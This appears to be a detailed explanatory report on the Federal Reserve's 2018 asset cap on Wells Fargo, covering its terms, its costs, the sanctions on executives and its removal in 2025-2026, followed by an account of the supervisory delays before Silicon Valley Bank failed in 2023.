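The conditions set no measurable targets. They left the Fed to decide when the plans were "acceptable" and the review satisfactory, which made it hard to predict how long the cap would last. Roll Call's *Latest Wells Fargo Penalties Add Fuel to Dodd-Frank Debate* (2018) reported that Sloan hoped to have the plan adopted by September 30 and to satisfy the Fed "as quickly as possible". By May he expected the restriction to continue into 2019, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo will need a formal vote from the Federal Reserve* (2018).

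The Fed also changed who would decide whether to lift the cap. The order originally let the San Francisco Fed lift it with the agreement of the head of supervision, without a vote by the governors. Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, objected at a hearing in March 2018 and again by letter in April. On May 10 the Fed's new chair, Jerome Powell, replied in a letter that the governors would vote. He also agreed to consider publishing the first review, according to her office's *After Push from Senator Warren, Federal Reserve Will Require Public Board Vote* (2018). Powell wrote in the same letter, quoted in BloombergQuint's *Wells Fargo's Growth Ban Won't End Until Vote of Full Fed Board*, that the company would have to make "significant progress" before the Fed gave it any relief.

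### Signatures, departing directors and letters of reprimand

None of the order's 14 paragraphs requires directors to leave, and none provides for the letters of reprimand. Those were among several other steps the Fed took or announced that evening, and press reports often treated them all as part of the order.

All 16 directors signed the order. The Federal Reserve's *Responding to widespread consumer abuses and compliance breakdowns by Wells Fargo* (2018) shows that the Fed insisted on this. The signatures were a condition of the settlement, not a duty under the order, and they made it hard for any director to claim later that they hadn't known what the company had promised.

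The Fed also announced that, "concurrently" with the order, Wells Fargo would replace three directors by April and a fourth by the end of the year. Wieczner (2018), in *Janet Yellen's Last Act at the Federal Reserve*, reported that the order forced these changes. But lawyers at Paul, Weiss (2018) noted that the order did not mandate them, and American Banker described them as a decision by Wells Fargo's own board. The company listed them among the improvements it was already making. The order's closest provision, in paragraph 2, requires the board to make sure its composition supports the company's strategy.

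Still, the Fed was probably involved in the directors' departures. It put them in the headline of its press release, with deadlines. The Fed and Wells Fargo had just finished what the New York Times called "three weeks of frenzied negotiations" (quoted in MediaPost's *Wells Fargo To Take A Hit On Growth As Fed Scolds It*). A month later, the company announced that four directors would leave (Burgess, 2019, *Learning from the Past, Transforming for the Future*).

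Michael Gibson, the Fed's director of supervision, sent the letters of reprimand. Gibson (2018) wrote in his letter to the sitting board, *Performance of the Wells Fargo & Company Directors*, that its oversight had not met the Fed's expectations. Managers had assured directors since February 2014 that they were dealing with sales abuses, but their reports generally lacked detail and came without concrete plans or ways to measure progress. Directors should have received better plans on such a critical issue.

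The letter to John Stumpf, the former chairman and chief executive, was harsher. In *Accountability as Chair of Wells Fargo & Company Board of Directors*, Gibson (2018) told Stumpf that he had known of specific sales problems but had not made sure the full board received detailed and timely reports. Gibson added that Stumpf had kept supporting the sales goals and had resisted other directors' attempts to hold executives accountable. A third letter, *Accountability as Lead Independent Director of Wells Fargo & Company* (Gibson, 2018), went to Stephen Sanger, who had led the outside directors from 2012 to 2016. According to Paul, Weiss, Gibson criticized Sanger for not demanding more information from managers, which the company's own guidelines expected him to do.

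These letters did not fine or ban anyone. Their effect came from publication, since supervisors normally keep their opinions of individual directors confidential.

### What was new about the cap

Growth limits on banks were not new in 2018, although American Banker reported that year that no federal regulator had ever restricted a bank's growth before. Section 8, in the U.S. Code's *Title 12—Banks and Banking*, lets regulators "restrict the growth of the institution," and prompt corrective action automatically limits the growth of undercapitalized banks. Karen Petrou, a consultant on bank regulation, said in American Banker's *Wells Fargo's asset cap is turning 5. How will it end?* (2023) that growth caps were common for banks short of capital, but that imposing one over consumer abuses and weak controls was unprecedented. The OCC had also made some effort to limit Wells Fargo's growth in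 late 2016, according to *Yellen's blow to Wells Fargo* (Keller, Nasiripour and Hamilton, 2018).

A closer precedent comes from outside banking. Fannie Mae is a government-sponsored company that buys mortgages from lenders. Its supervisor at the time, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), found that employees had manipulated the company's accounts between 1998 and 2004 to trigger bonuses for senior executives. In May 2006, OFHEO (2006) announced that Fannie Mae would have to hold its mortgage portfolio at its December 31, 2005 level. That was $727 billion, according to Asset Securitization Report's *MBS market pros see limited impact after OFHEO reprimands Fannie Mae*. OFHEO cited weak internal controls, risk management and accounting, much as the Fed did 12 years later, and its director could lift the limit after judging the company's plans and progress.

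But OFHEO capped only one class of assets, while the Fed froze all of Wells Fargo's. Fannie Mae reported that it could submit a plan within 60 days that included moderate yearly growth in the portfolio, whereas the Fed allowed no yearly increase. OFHEO and the Securities and Exchange Commission also collected a $400 million penalty, while the Fed imposed no fine. Lockhart (2008), in *Statement of OFHEO Director James B. Lockhart*, announced the end of the whole OFHEO consent order after two years.

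Every large US banking group already faced a different kind of size limit. Kress (2019) explains that the Fed may not approve a merger that would give one group more than 10 percent of the country's deposits or liabilities. A group can still pass that level by growing on its own. The Wells Fargo cap prevented growth by either route. In 2018, the Fed for the first time stopped all growth at a very large and financially strong banking group because of how its managers and directors had run it.

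Under the cap, Wells Fargo could still accept deposits, make loans and pay dividends, and its customers did not have to find another bank. This made the cap easier to impose than the loss of deposit insurance, and it kept the immediate cost small. Wells Fargo expected to lose $300 million to $400 million of profit in 2018, less than 2 percent of the $22.2 billion it had earned in 2017. Its executives still planned to pay shareholders more than in the year before, according to Keller and colleagues.

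The cap would cost Wells Fargo more the longer it stayed in place. If the company would otherwise have grown by 3 percent a year, the cap would leave it about $59 billion smaller after one year and about $311 billion smaller after five. In 2017 the company earned about 1.1 cents for each dollar of assets. At that rate it would give up around $0.6 billion of profit in the first year and $3.4 billion in the fifth. These figures are probably too high, because a capped bank can replace its least profitable assets with better ones, although the easy replacements eventually run out. The total cost of the cap depended partly on how fast the company repaired its controls, whereas the company would have known the full cost of a fine on the first day.

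Investors seem to have expected more damage than the company did. Its shares fell by about 6 percent in trading that evening. The company was worth nearly $300 billion at the end of 2017, so the fall amounted to about $18 billion, more than 40 times the profit it expected to lose in 2018. Some of the fall may reflect fear of further sanctions or surprise at the Fed's severity, but the shares would hardly have fallen so far if investors had expected the cap to end within months.

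### The objections in 2018 and later

The legal objection to the order is that its grounds were vague. David Zaring, who teaches financial regulation at the Wharton School, did not doubt that Wells Fargo's practices were deficient. But he told American Banker in 2023 that judgments about risk management are subjective, and that a regulator could use the same argument against any financial institution at any time.

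Section 8 lets the Fed limit a holding company's growth, but only to correct conditions that result from a violation of law or an unsafe or unsound practice. In the order, the Fed connects the growth limit to such conditions by blaming the company's weak compliance on its pursuit of growth. The Fed also cites its regulation requiring large holding companies to manage risk across the whole group, which could have given it a ground that did not depend on the meaning of "unsafe or unsound".

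No court tested whether the Fed could impose the cap, because Wells Fargo consented to it. If the bank had refused, it could have cited the 1981 Gulf Federal decision, which required a threat to an institution's finances, and pointed out that the Fed had not questioned its financial condition. The Fed could have answered that poor control of a $2 trillion company eventually threatens its finances too. The Fed's case was plausible, but the order does not prove that a supervisor could impose such a cap on a bank that fought it.

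Critics also called the cap disproportionate. Nancy Bush, an analyst who had covered banks for 35 years, told American Banker that it was "more draconian" than anything she could remember. Charles Elson, a professor of corporate governance who owned Wells Fargo shares, supported replacing directors but objected that the cap punished shareholders, whom managers had already harmed. The cap did punish shareholders, but so does any fine the company pays. Shareholders also elect the directors, and in 2017, after the scandal became public, they had reelected all of them.

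Greg Baer, the head of a trade group for large banks, later asked how stopping Wells Fargo from opening branches or underwriting municipal bonds made it any safer. This is a better objection, because the cap restricted well-run businesses along with bad ones. Kress raises a similar problem with size limits in general, which don't account for how complex a bank's business is. A $2 trillion bank that only takes deposits and makes consumer loans might be easier to manage than a $250 billion group that deals in complicated securities.

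Sloan weakened the case against the cap by calling it "manageable". Janet Yellen, the Fed's chair, acknowledged in a letter to Warren, quoted by Keller and colleagues, that the cap was "more stringent" than earlier penalties for similar practices at other holding companies, but she justified it by the "pervasive and persistent" misconduct. The Fed had also tried milder measures for more than four years, and the company had still not produced an acceptable plan, so it is hard to call the cap excessive. The advocacy group Better Markets complained instead, in *Fed's Action Against Wells Fargo Sends Message*, that the Fed had waited almost a year and a half after the scandal broke.

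Lawyers for banks worried more about the treatment of individuals. The law firm Vorys argued in *Bank Directors and the Wells Fargo Order* (2018) that the Fed had publicly declared people guilty without a hearing and had given private plaintiffs a "roadmap" for suing them. It also thought the departures looked like an "indirect" removal of directors. Formal removal would have required the Fed to meet the strict tests in section 8. Gibson's letters rested partly on an investigation that Wells Fargo's independent directors had commissioned, so the criticisms were not new. But a reprimand offers no hearing and no obvious way to appeal. The letter to the sitting board also went to directors who had not been there during the worst years, as nine of the 16 had joined since 2015.

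The timing attracted suspicion because February 2 was Yellen's last working day as chair. Fed officials replied that they had been working on the order for some time and that the company had only just agreed to it. Powell's involvement supports their account and shows that Yellen did not force the cap on an unwilling successor. According to Paul, Weiss, he had reportedly overseen the negotiations, and he voted for the order along with Yellen and Governor Lael Brainard. The fourth governor, Randal Quarles, abstained, reportedly because he had an investment in Wells Fargo. Powell took over as chair the following Monday, and within a month he told senators that the Fed would "not lightly lift" the restrictions.

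The suggestion of political pressure is harder to dismiss. In *Warren Statement on Fed Chair Yellen's Regulatory Actions Against Wells Fargo* (2018), which her office issued the same day as the order, Senator Elizabeth Warren credited Yellen with pushing out directors after months of requests. Warren had asked the Fed in June 2017 to remove 12 of them. Vorys conceded that the Fed does not control what senators publish, but Yellen had written to Warren about the order on the day the Fed issued it. Pressure came from both parties. In December 2017, President Trump promised on Twitter that penalties against Wells Fargo would go ahead and might be "substantially increased". None of this shows that politics produced the cap, and the Fed had ample grounds for it in its own files. But Powell's agreement to hold a vote on lifting the cap was a direct concession to a senator.

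## Wells Fargo under the cap and after it, 2018 to 2026

Wells Fargo adjusted its balance sheet to the cap within weeks. In the first quarter of 2018 it cut deposits from other financial institutions by $15 billion, according to Risk.net's *Wells Fargo cuts deposits to meet Fed order*. It ended the year with $1.895 trillion in assets, $56 billion less than at the end of 2017, according to Risk.net's *Fed shackles weigh on Wells Fargo*. The company therefore had room to grow under the cap during the first year.

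Wells Fargo was much slower to repair its controls. The Fed rejected the company's first plan in the second half of 2018, according to InvestmentNews' *Wells Fargo asset cap has hit bank hard* (2020). Executives had told investors that the company might satisfy the Fed by the end of that year, but they pushed the forecast back twice and then withdrew it. Timothy Sloan, the chief executive, resigned in March 2019, soon after the OCC took the rare step of publicly criticizing the bank. The board spent six months looking for an outsider to replace him and chose Charlie Scharf, who started in October. Several other senior executives also left that year.

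Scharf's team missed an April 2020 deadline for a new plan but submitted one later that year. The company then had to carry out the plan and obtain the first independent review, which it sent to the Fed in 2024. The 2018 order had required that review by September 30, 2018, so it was about six years late.

Hannah Levitt of Bloomberg interviewed more than a dozen people close to the company and the Fed about the reasons for the delay. She reported in *Wells Fargo executives plot life after $36 billion punishment* that executives had underestimated how many problems they would find. In one branch, a manager looking into a customer's complaint opened a closet and found a pile of unopened deposit bags. The bank had no adequate system for ensuring that branches processed such deposits quickly, and it had thousands of other processes to check for similar gaps.

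Scharf hired thousands of people to oversee risks and controls. They spent years mapping processes and listing weaknesses, and each weakness took months to fix. A panel then questioned the executive responsible for the repair and scored the work from 1 to 100. If the score was too low, the executive had to redo part of the work. The company and the Fed also took months to agree on what "adopt and implement" a plan meant in the order, which caused further delay.

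### The 2020 exemption for small-business loans

In spring 2020, deposits surged as the government and the Fed put trillions of dollars into the economy. Other banks could grow, but Wells Fargo's executives met online every day to keep the company under the cap, and they turned some deposits away.

The government also asked banks to arrange emergency loans to small businesses through the Paycheck Protection Program. Wells Fargo announced that it could arrange only $10 billion of them before reaching its cap, which annoyed some Fed officials. On April 8 the Federal Reserve (2020) agreed not to count these loans toward the cap, along with loans under its own planned Main Street Lending Program. Wells Fargo had to give any benefit from the exempt loans to the Treasury or to Fed-approved nonprofits that supported small businesses. The exemption would last only as long as the two programs, and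 the rest of the 2018 order stayed in force.

The program's first $349 billion ran out days later. By then Wells Fargo had arranged only about $120 million of loans, according to Levitt, and its small-business customers were furious. Those loans were little more than 1 percent of what the bank had expected to lend even without the exemption, so the cap does not explain the shortfall. Still, the Fed had found a way to protect borrowers in an emergency without letting the company profit from the exemption.

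### New penalties, and the end of older orders

Other authorities continued to punish Wells Fargo while the cap was in place. The largest cases were:

| Date | Authority | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2018 | CFPB and OCC | $1 billion | Improper charges on car loans and mortgages |
| August 2018 | Justice Department | $2.1 billion | Misrepresenting mortgages sold to investors between 2005 and 2007 |
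| February 2020 | Justice Department and Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | $3 billion | The fake accounts and other sales abuses |
| September 2021 | OCC | $250 million | Weak handling of struggling mortgage borrowers and failure to comply with a 2018 order |
| December 2022 | CFPB | $3.7 billion, including more than $2 billion for customers | Abuses in car loans, mortgages and deposit accounts |

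These amounts come to about $10 billion. Some of the conduct was much older than the cap, but the 2021 penalty is direct evidence that the bank was still failing to fix problems a regulator had ordered it to fix. The 2020 settlement included a deferred prosecution agreement, under which the Justice Department would not pursue criminal charges if the company kept to its terms.

Meanwhile, regulators ended 13 consent orders between Scharf's arrival and the end of May 2025, seven of them in 2025, according to Banking Dive. In February 2024 the OCC ended its 2016 order on sales practices. A year later the Federal Reserve (2025) ended two orders from 2011, one of which concerned the subsidiary that had steered customers into subprime loans. In March 2025 the OCC ended its 2021 order on mortgage borrowers, as Reuters' *Wells Fargo takes another step forward as OCC terminates 2021 consent order*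 reported.

Regulators closed six orders in about five years and then seven in five months. The pace may have picked up because the bank finished repairs that had taken years at about the same time. But the closures also followed a change of administration and coincided with a wider easing of supervision, so the count alone is weak evidence that the bank was improving faster.

### Sanctions on individuals

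The OCC went further than the Fed's letters of reprimand and brought cases against 11 former executives over the sales abuses. The main results are below.

| Executive | Position | What the OCC sought in January 2020 | Final result |
|---|---|---|---|
| John Stumpf | Chief executive | Settled that month | $17.5 million and a ban from banking |
| Carrie Tolstedt | Head of the Community Bank | $25 million and a ban | $17 million and a ban (2023) |
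| James Strother | General counsel | $5 million | $3.5 million (2021) |
| Hope Hardison | Head of human resources | Settled that month | $2.25 million |
| Michael Loughlin | Chief risk officer | Settled that month | $1.25 million |
| David Julian | Chief auditor | $2 million | $100,000 (2025) |
| Paul McLinko | Audit director | $500,000 | $50,000 (2025) |
| Claudia Russ Anderson | Community Bank risk officer | $5 million and a ban | No fine and no ban (2025) |

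The OCC (2020) announced the first settlements and the charges on the same day. Three less senior executives settled that September. They included Matthew Raphaelson, the Community Bank's finance officer, who accepted a ban and a $925,000 penalty, according to a second OCC release (2020).

The two most senior executives lost more in pay than in fines. Stumpf forfeited about $70 million, according to a regreport.info (2020) report on his consent order. Wells Fargo took back $67 million from Tolstedt, according to American Banker's *Ex-Wells Fargo executive Carrie Tolstedt agrees to $17 million fine*. Together, that is about three times what the OCC collected from all the executives it pursued. The SEC (2020) announced that Stumpf also paid $2.5 million to settle charges that he had misled investors about the Community Bank's success.

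Tolstedt was the only executive to face criminal charges. She pleaded guilty to obstructing a bank examination, which carries up to five years in prison, according to the Justice Department. Prosecutors asked for 12 months. In September 2023 the judge sentenced her to three years of probation, including six months of home confinement, fined her $100,000, and ordered 120 hours of community service (ThinkAdvisor, *Ex-Wells Fargo Exec Avoids Prison Over Accounts Scandal*, 2023).

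Russ Anderson, Julian and McLinko contested the charges at a 38-day administrative hearing. In January 2025 Michael Hsu, then acting head of the OCC, ordered Russ Anderson to pay $10 million and banned her from banking. The OCC (2025) found that she had played down the misconduct and given examiners false or incomplete information. Hsu also ordered the two auditors, Julian and McLinko, to pay $8.5 million between them. All three appealed to federal courts.

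The OCC never defended those decisions before the judges. In April it settled with the auditors for $150,000 in total (OCC, 2025). In October it dropped Russ Anderson's fine in a consent order that replaced Hsu's decision, according to Orrick's *OCC settles with former bank officer and drops $10M civil penalty* (2025). She can work at a bank again if she gives its president or chief executive a copy of the order.

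Russ Anderson's lawyers told American Banker that the case never had merit. Christopher McNeil, the administrative law judge who heard all three cases, defended the process but guessed that the OCC had expected to lose on appeal. The OCC insisted, in a statement quoted in American Banker's *OCC settles its last remaining Wells Fargo case for $0*, that its evidence supported every action. No appeals court ruled, so the settlements do not show who was right, but executives who held out for five years did far better than most of those who settled early. The three defenses may have cost more than $100 million, but Wells Fargo's insurance paid the lawyers.

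### What the cap cost the bank and its customers

While Wells Fargo's assets stayed flat, JPMorgan Chase's grew by 76 percent and those of Bank of America and Citigroup by 44 percent each, according to National Mortgage News' *Wells Fargo sheds asset cap, ending seven years of handcuffs*. Risk.net's *Wells Fargo’s seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* calculates that other large US banks grew by 18.5 to 141.8 percent between the end of 2017 and March 2025. If Wells Fargo had grown at the same rate as Bank of America, it would have had about $860 billion more in assets.

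Bloomberg used comparisons of this kind to estimate lost profit. It assumed that without the cap Wells Fargo's assets would have grown as fast as its competitors', and multiplied the shortfall in assets by a profit margin. In August 2020 the estimated loss was about $4 billion. It had reached $36 billion by February 2025 and $39 billion by June, according to InvestmentNews' *Fed ends Wells Fargo's asset cap restriction, opening long-blocked path to growth* (2025). The estimate grew by less than $2 billion a year in the first two and a half years and by about $7 billion a year after that, because the gap with other banks kept widening.

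The estimates are probably too high as a measure of lost profit alone. They assume Wells Fargo would have kept pace with its rivals, which is doubtful for a bank in the middle of a scandal. They also assume a normal margin on the assets the bank would have added, which would probably have been among its least profitable. The cap also did not always bind. In 2023 Scharf said it was "not a material limitation" at the time, because deposits and loan demand were weak, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo CEO Says Fed Asset Cap Will Cause Pain, Eventually*.

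But the estimates leave out customers who went elsewhere and may not return, and the cost of fixing the bank's controls. Scharf put spending on risk and controls at $2 billion a year, though other regulators' orders required much of that work anyway. Even half of Bloomberg's figure would be almost twice the $10 billion in penalties the company faced over the same period.

Wells Fargo gave up some kinds of business more readily than others. By the end of 2019 it had cut its cash holdings and expanded its short-term loans secured by securities, Risk.net reported in *How the Fed’s asset cap changed Wells Fargo*. Commercial lending grew more slowly than it might have, and the wealth management business lost staff or clients, according to National Mortgage News. In consumer lending, the bank favored borrowers with high credit scores.

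Siddharth Vij, a finance professor at the University of Georgia, and his coauthors studied how the cap affected deposits. Vij told the Charlotte Observer that Wells Fargo had lost 2.2 percent of all US bank deposits because of it. *What's next for Wells Fargo as asset cap penalty ends?* (Muccigrosso, 2025) reports that the bank kept households and small customers but let go of larger corporate deposits, many of which went to regional banks. The cap thus mostly spared households, as Sloan had promised in 2018. But corporate deposits often exceed the insurance limit, and companies can withdraw them quickly in a panic, so the cap may have moved some risk to smaller banks.

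The evidence on borrowers is more limited. A UC Davis study found that people in areas with Wells Fargo branches were on average 4 percent more likely to use non-bank lenders after 2016. However, the study measures the loss of trust that followed the scandal and cannot show how the cap affected the supply of loans.

Chris Kotowski, an analyst at Oppenheimer, called the cap "absurd" because it pushed the bank to shed its safest assets, such as cash kept at the Fed, to make room for more profitable ones. The cap did create that incentive, but the effect seems to have been small. In 2018 Wells Fargo's risk-weighted assets, a measure that counts riskier assets more heavily, fell by 3 percent, as did its total assets. Over the whole period, the average riskiness of its assets lagged behind that of its peers, according to Risk.net.

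Shareholders fared better than the estimates of lost profit suggest. Todd Baker, a senior fellow at Columbia University, told Banking Dive that Wells Fargo had moved toward businesses that needed less capital and had earned a competitive return on equity. He thought the restrictions had probably made it a better and more efficient bank.

### The decision to lift the cap

The Fed's Board of Governors voted unanimously to remove the cap. The decision took effect on May 30, 2025, and the Fed announced it on June 3. The board's seven members were Jerome Powell, Philip Jefferson, Michelle Bowman, Michael Barr, Lisa Cook, Adriana Kugler and Christopher Waller. Capital Brief reported that the announcement came about six months earlier than the market had expected.

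The Federal Reserve's two-page *Order Removing Growth Restriction in Cease and Desist Order Issued Upon Consent* records that the San Francisco Fed had carried out "numerous supervisory activities" to assess Wells Fargo's progress, and that the governors found the company had met the conditions for removing the cap. In its press release, the Federal Reserve (2025) added that it had reviewed the repairs and the outside assessments and had itself assessed how the company was run. Neither document explains what the tests were or how the company performed on them.

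The rest of the 2018 order stayed in force, including the requirement for a second independent review. In *Statement on Wells Fargo Asset Cap Termination by Governor Michael S. Barr*, Barr (2025) credited "focused management leadership, strong board oversight, and strict supervision" and added that all three would have to continue.

The next day, Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Maxine Waters, the senior Democrats on the two congressional banking committees, asked the Fed's governors to reverse the decision. In a letter published by House Financial Services Committee Democrats (2025), they argued that the Fed should have lowered the cap or broken up the company. They listed three recent cases: an OCC enforcement action in September 2024 over weak anti-money-laundering controls, a CFPB lawsuit in December over fraud on the payment network Zelle, and a $35 million SEC fine in January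 2025 over the handling of clients' cash. They also asked for five years of examination reports. Better Markets' *The Fed removed the asset cap imposed on Wells Fargo* (2025) highlighted their charge that the decision was a giveaway to Wall Street.

The money laundering case is more damaging than the Zelle lawsuit, which was an allegation and also named JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. The money laundering case concerned a company-wide control program, after the bank had spent more than six years under the cap. Jeremy Kress, a law professor at the University of Michigan, told the Charlotte Observer that a bank that could not keep its "entire house clean" needed closer supervision.

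The letter also cited evidence that the original problem was returning. In April 2025 the Committee for Better Banks, a group of current and former bank employees, reported that 84 percent of the Wells Fargo branch workers it surveyed worried about pressure to meet sales goals. A union trying to organize the bank's staff had set up the group, and workers with complaints may have been more likely to respond. But employees had been right about sales pressure before 2016, when managers and examiners were wrong. The Fed could have answered the survey by publishing its own review's findings on sales goals.

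Politics probably did not decide the vote. The company had submitted the independent review before the 2024 election, and governors appointed by presidents of both parties supported the removal, including Barr, who had favored strict supervision and had given up his post as vice chair for supervision to avoid a clash with the new administration. The more serious criticism is that, although Powell kept his promise to Warren to hold a vote, the public learned of it only afterward and saw almost none of the evidence.

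### The end of the order and the return to growth

On March 5, 2026, nine months after announcing the end of the cap, the Federal Reserve (2026) ended the whole 2018 order. It said Wells Fargo had shown that its improvements were effective and had completed both independent reviews. The repairs had taken "nearly a decade". The bank had no public consent orders against it for the first time in at least 15 years, according to Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026).

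Wells Fargo had already begun to grow quickly. Its assets rose by $82 billion in the third quarter of 2025 and passed $2 trillion for the first time, according to Risk.net's *Wells Fargo assets surpass $2trn as cap lift fuels expansion*. They rose by another $85.7 billion in the fourth quarter, to $2.15 trillion. This was the fastest growth that quarter among the eight largest and most interconnected US banks, according to *Wells Fargo posts fastest assets growth among US G-Sibs*. In half a year the company grew by about 8 percent, about as much as JPMorgan Chase grew in an average year while Wells Fargo was under the cap.

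Some of the growth was in riskier or more complex business. Executives became more willing to lend to consumers with lower credit scores. An analyst at Morningstar told The Daily Upside that the bank had also climbed from 14th to eighth among investment banks within a year. This doesn't mean that the controls were failing, but the Fed had seen the company grow freely for only three quarters when it judged that the repairs would last.

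### Did the cap cause the reforms?

The best evidence for the cap is that under it Wells Fargo eventually did the work that more than four years of private pressure had not produced, and did it to the Fed's satisfaction. Even Warren and Waters, who thought the repairs were incomplete, called the cap a valuable tool for focusing the leadership's attention. Investors helped, because the cap weighed on the share price and they followed the company's progress closely.

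The Fed had also seen a smaller growth limit work on the same company. In 2016 Wells Fargo twice failed a review of its "living will", a plan for winding down a large bank in an emergency. The Fed barred it from making certain acquisitions and setting up international units. Within months the company submitted a new plan, and regulators approved it. But rewriting a document was much easier than meeting the 2018 order, which required the company to change how more than 200,000 people worked.

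The cap was probably not enough by itself, judging by its first two years. Wells Fargo was under the same cap with Sloan as with Scharf, but it didn't produce a plan it could carry out until Scharf had taken over. The change of management therefore seems to have mattered more at that point. The cap may have helped cause that change, though Sloan resigned just after public criticism from the OCC. The bank's leaders also credited management. Scharf cited "the work we've done", and the chairman, Steven Black, credited Scharf.

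But the cap also became more painful around the time Scharf arrived. In 2018 Wells Fargo was shrinking anyway, and Sloan could call the limit manageable. By the summer of 2020 the bank was turning customers away. Its net interest income, the difference between what it earns on loans and other assets and what it pays for funding, had fallen by 18 percent in the second quarter. John Shrewsberry, the chief financial officer, estimated that the fall might have been half as large if the bank could have grown. New managers and a stronger incentive came within months of each other, and their effects can't be separated using the experience of one bank.

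Other regulators' orders make the comparison even harder. The OCC and the CFPB had required overlapping repairs since 2016, and the Justice Department's 2020 agreement added a threat of prosecution. Wells Fargo would have had to do much of the same work without the cap. But the OCC's 2021 penalty shows that the bank did not always comply with orders, even while the cap was costing it money.

The cap probably did more to keep the reforms going than to start them, because each further year of delay cost the company more. Fed officials had not expected the cap to last so long, and neither had Sheila Bair, a former head of the FDIC, who thought the cap was appropriate. The long delay partly reflects how much was wrong with the company, but it also left customers for years with a bank whose controls the Fed still considered inadequate.

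The cap had a clearer effect on other banks, which came to fear it more than any fine. In October 2024 an analyst asked Jane Fraser, Citigroup's chief executive, whether the company was under a secret asset cap. Her first answer was vague, and Citigroup's shares fell 5 percent before she denied it.

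## Silicon Valley Bank: findings that were not escalated in time

Wells Fargo stayed profitable during the years it took to repair its controls, so slow escalation harmed its customers without threatening the bank. Silicon Valley Bank (SVB), a California bank for technology and life sciences companies, had much less time. It failed on March 10, 2023, while its supervisors were still drafting a memorandum of understanding.

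The San Francisco Fed, which also oversaw Wells Fargo, supervised both SVB and its parent, SVB Financial Group. It shared responsibility for the bank with the state supervisor, the California Department of Financial Protection and Innovation (DFPI). Between 2019 and 2021 the group grew from $71 billion to more than $211 billion in assets, according to the Federal Reserve's *Key Takeaways* from its April 2023 review of the failure. SVB's clients were raising large amounts of venture capital and depositing it in accounts that mostly exceeded the insurance limit. SVB invested most of this money in long-term securities. When interest rates rose in 2022, these securities lost value because new ones paid more. Technology companies were also raising less money and began to draw down their deposits.

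On March 8, 2023, SVB's parent announced that it had sold $21 billion of securities at an after-tax loss of $1.8 billion and hoped to raise $2.25 billion in capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and management expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more on March 10. Together, these withdrawals would have taken about 85 percent of the bank's deposits. By comparison, Washington Mutual lost $19 billion in deposits over 16 days in 2008. DFPI closed SVB on the morning of March 10.

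### From the liquidity findings to the unfinished memorandum

The Fed's review shows that supervisors knew about many of SVB's weaknesses well before the run.

| Date | What supervisors knew | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| May 3, 2021 | The group had passed $100 billion in assets; examiners had repeatedly noted weak risk management | Rated the bank 2 overall and 1, the best grade, for liquidity |
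| November 2, 2021 | SVB had poor liquidity stress tests and an inadequate plan for emergency funding | Issued two MRIAs and four MRAs on liquidity |
| May 31, 2022 | The board, the risk management program and internal audit were ineffective | Issued three MRIAs |
| From July 2022 | SVB repeatedly failed its own liquidity stress tests | Accepted that the shortfall was "operational" |
| August 17, 2022 | Governance was still weak | Lowered the bank's overall rating from 2 to 3, rated the parent's governance deficient, and soon began planning a memorandum |
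| November 15, 2022 | SVB's models of interest rate risk were unreliable | Issued an MRA |
| December 1, 2022 | Clients had withdrawn a net $49 billion that year, 12.5 percent of their balances | Sent a memo to senior supervisors |
| January 2023 | Interest rate risk had become a serious concern | Planned to lower the bank's rating for sensitivity to market risk |
| February 14, 2023 | Banks with large unrealized losses faced "significant safety and soundness risks" | Briefed the Fed's governors, using SVB as an example |
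| March 10, 2023 | Depositors were withdrawing their money | DFPI closed the bank with the memorandum still in draft |

SVB and its parent had 31 open safety and soundness findings when the bank failed, about three times as many as similar firms, according to the Federal Reserve's *Executive Summary*. Twelve were MRIAs. Fifteen had been open for more than a year, the oldest since June 2019. The total was high partly because the Fed was watching SVB more closely. In 2021 it approved an increase in its SVB team from about 8 people to 20. But supervisors also had plenty of evidence that SVB was falling behind.

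Supervisors were slowest to act on interest rate risk. SVB had broken its own long-term limits for it on and off since 2017. In April 2022 management responded to a breach by changing its assumptions about how long deposits would stay, which made the risk look smaller. In the same period it removed hedges against rising rates. Examiners had noticed deficiencies since their 2020 examination, but until November 2022 they raised these only in written advisories or spoken observations. A June 2022 report inside the Fed listed SVB among the banks with the largest unrealized losses relative to capital, according to the Federal Reserve's *Additional Topics*. It is unclear whether this warning changed the bank's supervision.

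The failed liquidity tests gave supervisors a stronger basis for action. The Fed concluded in its review that the shortfall had violated a Fed regulation and should have led to an MRIA demanding an immediate remedy. A violation is also grounds for a formal order under section 8, so supervisors could have gone further without having to argue about what counts as an unsafe practice. Instead, SVB arranged more funding too slowly and switched to less conservative test assumptions.

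In their May 2022 findings on governance, examiners told SVB's board to hold senior managers accountable for risk. Executives' bonuses depended on return on equity and shareholder returns, and the pay committee had decided not to reduce them over known weaknesses because it feared that executives would leave. The board responded to the findings in August by proposing to add risk measures to its pay decisions. It was still working on the changes on the day the bank failed, when SVB paid several executives and other staff their 2022 cash bonuses.

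### Why escalation stalled

When Fed supervisors rate a large company's governance "Deficient-1," they are supposed to follow up with an informal action unless they can justify not doing so. They gave SVB that rating in August 2022 and accepted that it needed a memorandum, but more than six months later they still hadn't issued one.

The drafting was slow partly because the San Francisco Fed, the Board's supervision staff and lawyers, and DFPI all took part and had to agree. They also waited to see whether upcoming examinations would give them more to include. The draft, published as DFPI's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023), covers oversight by directors and senior managers, risk management, information technology, liquidity, outside vendors and internal audit. On the day SVB failed, the draft was on its way to DFPI for another review.

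The downgrade had taken even longer. In October and November 2021, the new SVB team considered rating governance as deficient. But a different team had rated the company satisfactory in July, and the supervisors and Board staff involved decided they did not yet have enough support to reverse that judgment. Board staff let the San Francisco Fed delay the ratings by six months, which examiners used to review governance. The San Francisco Fed had formal authority to set the ratings itself, but in practice its supervisors sought the Board staff's agreement.

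The same Board staff graded the San Francisco Fed's work every year, which gave its supervisors a reason to defer to them. The Federal Reserve reported that for 2022 the staff gave San Francisco's supervision of large banks the top grade, "Strong," and praised the "superior ability" of the team supervising SVB. SVB's chief executive, Greg Becker, had joined the San Francisco Fed's board of directors in 2019, but the review found no evidence of unethical behavior by supervisors.

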